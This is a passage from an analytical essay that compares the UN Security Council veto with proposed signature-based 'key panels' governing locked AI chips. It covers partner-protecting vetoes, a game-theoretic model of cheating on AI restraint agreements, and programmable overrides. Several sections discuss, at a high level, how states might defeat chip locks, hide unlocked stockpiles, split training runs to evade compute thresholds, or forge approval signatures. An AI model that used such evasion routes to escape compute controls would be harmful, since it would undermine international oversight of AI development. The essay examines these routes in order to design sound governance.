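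Permanent members were using vetoes to protect friendly governments before the current alignments formed. Wouters and Ruys count 56 vetoes connected with South Africa, of which Britain cast 26, the United States 20 and France 10. In 1986 Britain and the United States blocked condemnation of South African attacks on neighbouring countries, and in 1987 and 1988 they blocked economic sanctions. The Soviet Union similarly protected Indonesia in 1964, after Indonesian paratroopers landed in Malaysia. Wouters and Ruys argue that governments close to a permanent member learn from such vetoes that they can get away with repeated violations.

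States seldom describe these vetoes as favours. The United States has often said that drafts criticising Israel were unbalanced because they did not clearly condemn attacks on Israeli civilians. Wouters and Ruys find this only partly convincing, because the United States vetoed a 2004 draft on Israel's killing of the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin even though the draft condemned all terrorist attacks on civilians.

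After China and Russia ended the Iran sanctions panel in September 2026, a Chinese diplomat told the General Assembly that China wanted to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong". According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), he blamed the United States for leaving the 2015 nuclear deal and attacking Iran during negotiations, both of which it had done. A veto can protect a partner and still rest on a real grievance, which makes it hard to write a rule against abusing the veto.

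### Does the veto create immunity or record it?

Russia defends the veto by arguing that a military resolution needs the support of the states able to carry it out. Peters, in *The war in Ukraine and the curtailment of the veto*, thinks this argument has some merit, since resolutions without that support would be "paper tigers" and would damage the Council's authority. Critics of the Baruch Plan's veto clause made much the same point in 1946. On this view, the veto only formalizes an immunity that great powers already have because of their armies and nuclear weapons.

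Britain, France and the Soviet Union all used their vetoes during the crises of 1956. Soviet troops stayed in Hungary, while Britain and France had left Egypt by Christmas, largely because the United States put financial pressure on Britain. The veto did not save Britain and France from having to withdraw, and the Soviet Union was strong enough to stay without it.

The argument is much weaker for allies. South Africa was not a great power, and the Council imposed an arms embargo on it in 1977, when the Western members allowed it to. Wider sanctions were also feasible in the 1980s, but Britain and the United States vetoed them. The veto gave such a country an immunity it would not otherwise have had. By this reasoning, the roughly sixty vetoes that have protected partners since 2000 are harder to defend than the nine about the vetoing state's own conduct.

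The argument also doesn't explain why a great power should be able to block mere criticism, since adopting a recommendation doesn't require an army. For this reason, Article 27(3) limits the duty to abstain to decisions that a great power could safely lose.

### How key holders could exempt themselves

If every key holder must sign, a state could refuse any limit on its own laboratories, as Russia rejected amendments about its own war. It could also refuse limits on a partner. Suppose a company from a key-holding state runs its models in a friendly country's data centres, and the other key holders want to restrict those data centres. The company's home government could refuse for both commercial and diplomatic reasons. Judging by the Council, states could end up protecting partners more often than themselves.

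A panel could try to copy the duty to abstain, and a chip would enforce it better than the Council has. The software could ignore the signature of any state named in a restriction. With five key holders, a restriction on French data centres would need the other four signatures, and France could not cite precedents to have its own signature counted.

But this would only work for rules that named somebody. A general cap on training would affect every state with a leading laboratory, so either all of them would be parties or none would. A major state would probably also refuse to approve the clause, because it would lose its protection against the other four.

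A state could also agree to the rules and keep some chips outside them. Aarne and Petrie mention secretly producing chips without locks and hiding stockpiles of older chips. Secretly developing a frontier model would take a great many chips, but running an existing model in a forbidden way might take only a few, unless it was done on a large scale. Registries, inspections and national intelligence agencies would therefore be better at catching secret training than small-scale misuse.

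A state with its own chip industry could leave openly, but Aarne and Petrie expect the switch back to unlocked chips to be gradual, which would give other states time to respond. A government could also try to defeat the locks on chips it already had. If this required skilled work on every device, it would be slow and affect a limited number of chips. A flaw common to all the devices would be much worse, because a state that found one might unlock a very large number of chips at once.

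As long as the locks on the chips held, they would enforce signed rules without an army, so a veto on a key panel would give its holder immunity it did not already have. If a state could break the locks or replace its chips, the rules would never really have bound it, and its signature would be more useful against other states than for protecting itself.

### A state that is free while the others are locked

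The worst case for a key panel is probably that one member breaks the rules and then blocks the others from loosening them. Suppose three states have agreed to a strict ruleset that only all three can change. State A secretly frees its own chips and begins training models far beyond the limit. When B and C find out, they want to loosen the rules so that they can catch up, or at least use their chips to defend themselves, but the change needs A's signature and A refuses.

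Russia's veto in February 2022 stopped the Council from acting, but many governments still imposed sanctions on Russia and sent weapons to Ukraine. On a key panel shared by states A, B and C, however, A would have a say over the chips that B and C needed to respond to it. B and C could build new chips without locks, but A would pull ahead in the meantime.

Aarne and Petrie warn that if one state finds a flaw before its rivals do, this could concentrate power in that state and push the others into drastic action to stop it. They think even the possibility could make a binding ruleset unacceptable to important states. This objection is serious because it applies even if no one cheats, as long as each government suspects that a rival might find a flaw first.

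### When would cheating pay?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would keep to an agreement with another state to restrain AI development. If both comply, each gets a value of 1. If one cheats and the other finds out, the agreement collapses and they race. If the race ends in a catastrophe, such as war or loss of control over AI, both get 0. Otherwise one state wins and the loser gets 0.

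Cheating does not pay as long as

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × cheater's chance of winning < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suppose that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe. On those assumptions, a state should comply unless cheating first would give it more than a 74% chance of winning (1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74). Aarne and Petrie argue that such good odds would be very unlikely if inspectors detected cheating quickly.

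The 10% is partly based on a survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise that estimate because a race without any agreement should be riskier, and because the survey question left out lesser disasters. The value of 1.5 for winning is closer to a guess. They say a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would value winning at between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would value it at near 1.

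The answer depends heavily on that guess. The table gives the highest chance of winning at which a state would still comply.

| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk | 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% | Always complies |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% | Always complies |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% | 83% |
| 10 | 11% | 11% | 14% | 25% |

If cheating first gave no advantage, each state would have a 50% chance of winning the race, so a state with a limit below 50% would cheat even without a head start. A government that valued winning at 3 would do this unless it thought the risk of catastrophe was above a third. A state would comply whatever its odds of winning only if the risk exceeded 1 − 1/v, where v is the value of winning. This threshold is 33% for a value of 1.5, 50% for 2 and 90% for 10.

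Several assumptions make the agreement look more stable than it would be. In the model, losing the race is no better than a nuclear war or extinction. Aarne and Petrie concede that most governments would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth half as much as the agreement, the 74% limit would fall to 61%, because a state would have less to lose by racing. The risk of catastrophe is also fixed in the model, although a state with a long lead could slow down and use some of that lead to work on safety.

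Another weakness is that the condition assumes each state trusts the other to comply. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Suppose winning is worth 1.5, the risk is 10% and the first to cheat has a 70% chance of winning. Cheating first is then worth 0.945, slightly less than the 1 each state gets if both comply. But a state that complies while its rival cheats gets only 0.405, and if both cheat at once each gets 0.675. A state therefore does better by cheating if it thinks its rival is more than 17% likely to cheat. If faster detection cut the first cheater's chance of winning to 60%, this threshold would rise to 58%. Good inspections would help mainly by making states less afraid of each other.

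The two states also start from unequal positions. Aarne and Petrie say that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might join an agreement. But with their example values, racing would be worth 8% more to that leader than the agreement, so it would not join. It would join if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than 17%, or if concessions from the other state raised the agreement's value by at least 8%. A real agreement would also involve more than two states, as well as private companies whose interests might differ from their governments'.

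The model still helps put rough numbers on Aarne and Petrie's preference for agreements that only verify behaviour. Under such agreements, the cheater's chance of winning stays fairly close to 50%. If locks held everyone else back, that chance might be 90%, and complying would make sense only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 26%. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where even a few hours of cheating could be decisive, because the response to a verified breach would come too late, but they do not find this very plausible at present.

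A panel could reduce the cheater's advantage with an escape clause that let any two of three states unlock everyone's chips. A state that broke the rules could then no longer hold the others to them. But two states could also use the clause when nobody had cheated, because they were tired of the limits, and the third could not veto the decision.

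## Attempts to limit the veto or act without the Council

Any permanent member can block changes to the veto, so governments that dislike it have mostly tried remedies that don't require amending the Charter, from voluntary pledges to military action without the Council's permission. Some of these remedies could work better on a key panel than they have at the UN, because a chip can enforce a voting rule that governments would ignore.

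### Changing the Charter

Under Article 108 of the Charter, two-thirds of the UN's 193 members, or 129 states, must vote for an amendment, and the same number must then ratify it, including all five permanent members. A single permanent member could therefore block an amendment abolishing the veto by not ratifying it, even if the other 192 members did.

Permanent members have given way on Council reform, though never on the veto. When the General Assembly voted in December 1963 to add four elected members to the Council, China was the only permanent member in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, while Britain and the United States abstained. All five had ratified the change by August 1965, probably because dozens of newly independent states wanted it and it did not affect the veto.

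The critics of 1945 also won a promise that the Assembly would consider holding a conference to review the Charter within ten years, which was close to what Fraser had wanted. But all five permanent members would have to ratify anything the conference proposed, and no such conference has ever met.

Since 2009 governments have discussed reform mainly in the Assembly's Intergovernmental Negotiations. CIVICUS Lens summarises the main positions on new members:

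| Group or state | New permanent seats | Would new permanent members have a veto? |
|---|---|---|
| African Union | Six, two of them for Africa | Yes |
| Brazil, Germany, India and Japan | Six | After a review period |
| Uniting for Consensus, a group led by Italy | None, but longer terms for rotating members | No |
| France and the United Kingdom | In favour | Yes |
| United States | Two for Africa | No |

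China supports more seats for Africa but opposes one for Japan. Russia supports reform in principle but opposes anything that would dilute its influence.

The African Union says it opposes the veto in principle, but that every permanent member should have it as long as any does. Extending the veto to new permanent members would be fair to Africa, but it would make deadlock more likely. Other governments want to abolish the veto. In Assembly debates, Argentina has called it a privilege that undermines equality among states, and Mexico has called it "harmful and paralysing". A larger group would keep it but limit when members can use it. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, governments promised to "intensify" their efforts to agree on the veto's future, but did not say what the agreement should contain. Security Council Report expects the veto to survive in its current form for the foreseeable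 future.

### Pledges to hold back

The modern campaign for voluntary restraint began after Kosovo. In late 1999 planners at the French foreign ministry started working on ways to curb the veto in humanitarian crises. The next year Canada set up an international commission on when states should intervene to protect people in other countries. Its December 2001 report introduced the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should step in when a government fails to protect its population from mass killing.

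The commission asked permanent members not to veto military intervention to protect people if a majority supported it and "their vital state interests are not involved". Each permanent member would judge its own vital interests, so the United States could say that Israel's security was one of them. The request also applied only to drafts authorising military intervention. The drafts on Syria, Gaza and Ukraine that permanent members later vetoed did not authorise any, so full compliance would not have prevented those vetoes.

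World leaders endorsed the responsibility to protect in 2005 but left out any call for restraint in using the veto, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and the United States.

In May 2012 Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland tried again with a draft General Assembly resolution. It asked permanent members to explain their vetoes in writing and not to block action against genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. The UN's chief lawyer advised that the draft needed a two-thirds majority instead of a simple one. The permanent members strongly opposed it, and some other governments worried that it would distract from talks on new Council seats. The sponsors withdrew it without a vote.

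Two voluntary pledges followed in 2015. France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states now support the proposal. The Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) Group, made up of 27 small and medium-sized states, drew up a Code of Conduct for every state that might serve on the Council. The 130 UN members that support the Code promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end atrocities. The United Kingdom made the word "credible" a condition of its support, perhaps because it feared that states would propose drafts for political reasons.

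Among the permanent members, only France supports the first pledge, and only France and the United Kingdom support the Code. Neither country has cast a veto since 1989, so they appear to have given up little. China, Russia and the United States have signed neither pledge.

The Code also requires very little of elected members. Those that support it may still abstain, and their abstention, like a no vote, withholds one of the nine yes votes that a resolution needs.

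Some lawyers argue that international law already limits the use of the veto. The legal scholar Jennifer Trahan contends that vetoing action against atrocities can violate the Genocide Convention and other fundamental rules. In September 2025 Slovenia's president urged the Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether such vetoes are lawful. Sceptics reply that governments worded the 2005 declaration carefully to avoid creating a legal duty for the Council to act. Even after a favourable opinion, somebody would still have to refuse to count the vote, which is the same problem that has defeated the duty to abstain.

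### An automatic debate

On 26 April 2022 the Assembly adopted Liechtenstein's proposal that a veto should trigger a public debate. The UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022) requires the Assembly's president to call a meeting on the situation within ten working days of a veto, unless the Assembly is already meeting in an emergency special session about it. The vetoing state may speak first. The resolution also invites the Council to send a special report at least 72 hours before the debate. The Council sent one for the April 2026 debate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript.

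A state does not have to explain its veto, but every state that cast one between the resolution's adoption and the end of 2025 chose to speak.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States co-sponsored the resolution. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier, so the three countries had an obvious reason to draw attention to its vetoes. They also had little to lose. France and the United Kingdom had long since stopped using the veto, and most American vetoes concerned Israel, which the Assembly was already discussing in an emergency session opened in 1997.

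Permanent members had used the veto on 20 occasions covered by the resolution by the end of August 2026, according to *The Veto Initiative* (2024), a United Nations University handbook chapter that its publisher has kept up to date. The Assembly debated 14 of them and dealt with the other six in emergency sessions. None of the 14 debates led to a resolution. The Assembly held a fifteenth debate on 1 October, about the Iran sanctions panel, and another in November, about Western Sahara. At the October debate, the Assembly's president said the procedure "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council, Global Issues reports.

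The debates give other governments a regular chance to respond. In March 2024 the ten elected members made their first joint statement in the Assembly, after the United States vetoed a resolution for a ceasefire in Gaza. Russia has used the debates to defend the veto, arguing that it pushes members to compromise and that many vetoes result from attempts to make an opponent look bad.

Denmark suggested in July 2022 that the elected members' "collective voice of conscience" may have helped the Council agree on aid to Syria after a Russian veto. The Council reached that agreement nine days before the General Assembly's debate, so nothing said in the debate could have produced it, though the prospect of the debate might have helped.

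### Did the debates reduce vetoes?

Vetoes became more common after the resolution. Counting from Sievers and Daws's list, permanent members blocked 14 proposals in the four and a half years before it and 22 in the four and a half years after. Russia's veto on Western Sahara came a few days after that second period ended.

| Year | Proposals blocked |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 |
| 2019 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 |
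| 2021 | 1 |
| 2022 | 4 (one before the resolution) |
| 2023 | 6 |
| 2024 | 7 |
| 2025 | 4 |
| 2026, to October | 3 |

Security Council Report concludes that the initiative has not curtailed the veto. Vetoes have continued, but the figures can't show how many there would have been without the debates. Nine of the 22 blocked proposals concerned the war in Gaza, and without them the total would be 13, almost the same as before the initiative. The fall in vetoes since 2024 doesn't show that the debates work either, because they had been running for two years when vetoes peaked.

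The resolution may also have changed which drafts came to a vote. A sponsor that expects a veto now gets a second public meeting at which to criticise it, so it has more reason to put the draft to a vote. A permanent member that dislikes the publicity has more reason to block a draft privately before it reaches a vote. The first effect would raise the number of vetoes and the second would lower it, even if permanent members were as willing to block drafts as before.

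A better test would compare subjects already under discussion in an emergency session, where a veto need not trigger an extra debate, with all other subjects. If publicity deterred vetoes, they should have become rarer on the other subjects relative to those in emergency session. But most vetoes on the emergency-session subjects concern two wars, so the comparison would mainly measure how those wars went.

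### When the Assembly steps in

Since 1950, the Assembly has claimed the right to do more than debate. The Soviet Union ended its boycott of the Council that August and could again veto decisions on Korea. The United States, which could count on a large majority in the Assembly, responded by proposing the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, adopted on 3 November 1950. Under the resolution, the Assembly takes up a threat to peace when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. It can recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

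If the Assembly is not in session, it can meet within 24 hours at the request of any nine Council members or a majority of its own members. The Council's vote to call the meeting is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. The Assembly then needs a two-thirds majority of those voting to make a recommendation.

The Assembly has recommended the use of force under this procedure only once. In February 1951, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, it called on states to assist the UN action there. Scholars disagree about how much this added, since the Council had already recommended military help for South Korea.

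In 1956, after Britain and France used their vetoes over Suez, the Assembly created the first armed UN peacekeeping force, according to a United Nations University guide to the Assembly's powers. The force needed Egypt's consent to enter, and it left when Egypt withdrew that consent in 1967, shortly before the next war with Israel. Under Chapter VII, the Council can order a state to accept a mission, but the Assembly has no such power. The Assembly also cannot impose sanctions or refer a case to the International Criminal Court.

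On 27 February 2022, two days after Russia vetoed the draft condemning its invasion of Ukraine, eleven Council members voted to send the matter to the General Assembly. Russia voted no, but its vote did not block the decision. On 2 March the Assembly deplored the invasion and demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. Russia ignored the demand. In November the Assembly recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused, and six months later the Council of Europe set one up in The Hague.

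The procedure is also still in use, although the majority that created it no longer exists. Since 1997 the Assembly has repeatedly used it to criticise Israel over American objections. In December 2024 the Assembly demanded a permanent ceasefire in Gaza, but this did not end the war.

Johnson (2014), in *Uniting for Peace*, argues that the Assembly's power to act during a deadlock does not come from the 1950 resolution. Security Council Report summarises his reasons. The resolution let the Assembly meet quickly when it sat for only part of the year, and let it avoid a Charter rule against making recommendations on matters the Council was handling. The Assembly now meets all year, and in practice it takes up such matters anyway. In 2016 it set up a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria, and in 2023 it set up another to trace missing people there, both without using Uniting for Peace.

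Gaston (2026), in *Beyond the Veto*, wants the Assembly to go further and preserve some of the work of the UN mission in Western Sahara, which ended in October. The Suez force is a precedent, but it also shows the main obstacle, which is the need for the host state's consent. An Assembly mission could not operate on territory Morocco controls unless Morocco agreed, and Morocco welcomed the end of the UN mission.

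The Assembly is therefore most useful when willing states can do the work themselves. It or another organisation can supply the money, staff and legal mandate needed to collect evidence or keep a register, but stopping an army requires a stronger army or influence over the government that commands it.

### Force without permission

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in 1999 without a Council vote because Russia would have vetoed the action. The bombing lasted 78 days. Two days after it started, Russia proposed a resolution demanding that it stop. Only Russia, China and Namibia voted for the resolution, and the other twelve members voted against it. In June, after Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw from Kosovo, the Council approved a UN administration and an international force there. An independent commission later called the bombing "illegal but legitimate".

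The United States and Britain had less support for invading Iraq. In November 2002 the Council had unanimously given Iraq a final chance to disarm and warned of serious consequences. Britain, Spain and the United States then sought a second resolution to clear the way for war. France said on 10 March 2003 that it would vote no, and Russia also threatened a veto. But the sponsors were struggling to find even the nine votes needed to pass it. They dropped the resolution on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later. The American and British governments claimed that Council resolutions from 1990 and 1991 still authorised force. Most international lawyers disagreed, and Kofi Annan, then the UN Secretary-General, later called the war illegal.

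The draft second resolution on Iraq in 2003 would probably have failed even without a veto. The British government blamed France's veto threat, which was convenient because a veto suggests that one state is defying everyone else. Letting states act alone whenever the Council is blocked would therefore require a way to tell whether a majority supports them, and sponsors who expect to lose have a reason to avoid a vote that would show they lack a majority.

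In both wars, the threat of a veto kept the Council from approving the attack but did not prevent it. A state or alliance with strong enough forces could go ahead and accept the diplomatic consequences. Weaker states cannot do this, so acting without the Council mostly adds to the advantages of strong states.

### Remedies that a signature rule could enforce

Governments setting up a key panel could build a remedy into the signature rule before the first chip was made. A state could not later ignore that remedy without breaking the hardware, a safeguard the Charter could not provide. Recusing a state from decisions on restrictions that named it would work this way.

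An override is also easy to program, since Petrie and Aarne note that the logic for accepting updates can be as complex as designers need. A rule that normally requires signatures from all five key holders for a new restriction could also accept four if 100 of 150 other member states signed too. The chip would need to store 155 public keys, which would take little memory. Those other states would then have a power that the Assembly lacks, because their votes would change what the chips did.

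Persuading the key holders to accept this would be much harder. The United States promoted Uniting for Peace when it had the votes, and later saw other states use the procedure against its wishes. A government deciding whether to accept a permanent override for its most valuable computers would surely remember this. It might accept a narrower one, such as one that could only extend existing rules or impose a three-month pause.

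Requiring a reason for refusal is harder, because a state can refuse to sign by doing nothing. Designers would need to put a silent state at a disadvantage. For example, the number of signatures required could drop from five to four after thirty days unless a key holder filed a signed objection giving its reasons. An owner could keep an objection from reaching its chips, so an independent registrar, in effect the holder of a sixth key, would have to certify that nobody had objected.

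As a rough estimate, if five states each independently agree to nine proposals in ten, all five agree 59% of the time, and exactly one refuses 33% of the time. If having to give a reason deterred half of those lone objectors, the approval rate would rise to about 75%. But permanent members have readily defended their vetoes in the Assembly, which suggests that far fewer than half would be deterred. The chip could confirm that Russia had signed a document, but it could not assess the quality of the reason given or tell whether the document was blank.

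Keys could also make voluntary restraint harder to abandon. A permanent member that has promised not to veto can break its promise when the vote comes. A key holder could instead sign an emergency ruleset in advance and leave the signature with a trusted body. That body could release the signature in an emergency even if the state had changed its mind. Because a signature covers one exact file, the panel would have to foresee the danger and write the rules years ahead. The body holding the signatures might also release them too soon.

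### Exceptions that a chip cannot recognise

A pledge not to use the veto in cases of "mass atrocity" depends on somebody deciding that one is happening. A promise not to protect a "dangerous model" would have the same problem. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could decide by itself whether a model is dangerous.

Designers could use a measurable criterion instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, describes a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. A rule could bar any key holder from vetoing a limit on training runs above 10^26 operations. Each chip would have to count its operations and combine its count with those of the other chips in the cluster.

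A developer could try to evade the limit by training a model up to 10^26 operations, saving it, and loading it as the start of a supposedly new run. Petrie and Aarne suggest making chips wait before they accept outside data. With a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 operations in steps would take at least 30 months. This would greatly slow the developer, but the number of operations is still a weak indicator of whether a model is dangerous.

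*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools, including on-chip metering, that do not yet exist in a form reliable enough for governance.

The alternative is to let people decide whether an exception applies and have the chip check their signatures. France has considered letting the UN Secretary-General refer mass atrocities to the Council, either on his own initiative or at the request of the UN human rights chief or of about fifty states from different regions. A chip could count fifty signatures declaring an emergency, or check a single signature from a panel of scientists. It would then apply the exception whether or not the declaration was true.

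This would move the argument from the veto to the choice of judges. The United Kingdom's insistence on "credible" drafts shows how early that argument can start. *How to Catch a GPU* divides an international AI agreement into its rules, an institution to settle disputes and punish violations, and the technical mechanisms. It studies only the mechanisms, but a workable exception would depend at least as much on the institution.

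### Who could change the rule later

The permanent members can block an amendment to the Charter, but they need at least 124 other states to pass one. Key holders might not need any other state's consent to change their system. Five states that had agreed to an override could later sign an update that removed it, and states without keys would lose that protection without having a say.

Designers could prevent this by requiring the wider membership's signatures for any change to the override. They could also build the override permanently into the chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that a firm commitment about future updates needs logic that nobody can modify. If that logic had a flaw, nobody could fix it on chips already in use. For instance, an attacker who found a way to forge the wider membership's approval could keep using it until the chips wore out.

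The veto has lasted eight decades, but a key holder's power over a given set of chips would fade within a few years as newer chips replaced them, so old mistakes would at least expire. States would have to decide what to put in each new generation of chips, which would give them the regular review that the veto's critics in 1945 never got.

The holders would still have an advantage in that review. They would probably include the states with the most important chip companies and factories, and those states could refuse to make chips that follow any other rule. A treaty that required factories to keep installing the same keys would entrench the holders much as Article 108 entrenches the permanent members. An agreement that covered only one generation of chips would avoid this, but any member could then leave every few years.

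### Acting without the panel

If one state blocked a new restriction, the others would have options like those the General Assembly has used over Ukraine. They could restrict their own companies by law, stop selling chips to the state that refused, and publish evidence of what its laboratories were doing. A meeting of all the member states could recommend these steps and give them some legitimacy. The others could take these steps without the consent of the state that refused, though that state would not be bound by them.

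A blocked licence would be much more serious than a vetoed resolution. A vote by 141 governments would not start a locked chip unless its makers had programmed it to count their votes, so any substitute for the General Assembly would have to exist before the dispute began.

Each key holder could sign six months of extra licences in advance and deposit them with an international body, which could release them if the panel deadlocked. This reserve would work with licences that simply carried dates, but not with Petrie's off-switch design, because nobody could sign its random numbers beforehand. The reserve would also weaken any intentional pause, since the body could restart chips that a key holder had stopped because of a real danger.

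States could also keep some unlocked chips for hospitals, power grids and emergencies, under inspection by the other members. Using them in a crisis would need no one's signature. But the chips would have to be too few or too slow for frontier training, or the exemption would become the easiest way to break the rules.

Without such arrangements, the nearest equivalents to Kosovo and Iraq would be attacking a rival's data centres to impose a restriction, or breaking the locks on one's own chips to escape one. As with the use of force, the strongest states would be the most able to do either. After both wars, the Council resumed work within weeks and passed resolutions on what should happen next. A key panel might not recover as easily, because once a state had broken the locks, the other members could no longer trust any chip of that design and would probably need new hardware before they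 could rely on the panel again.
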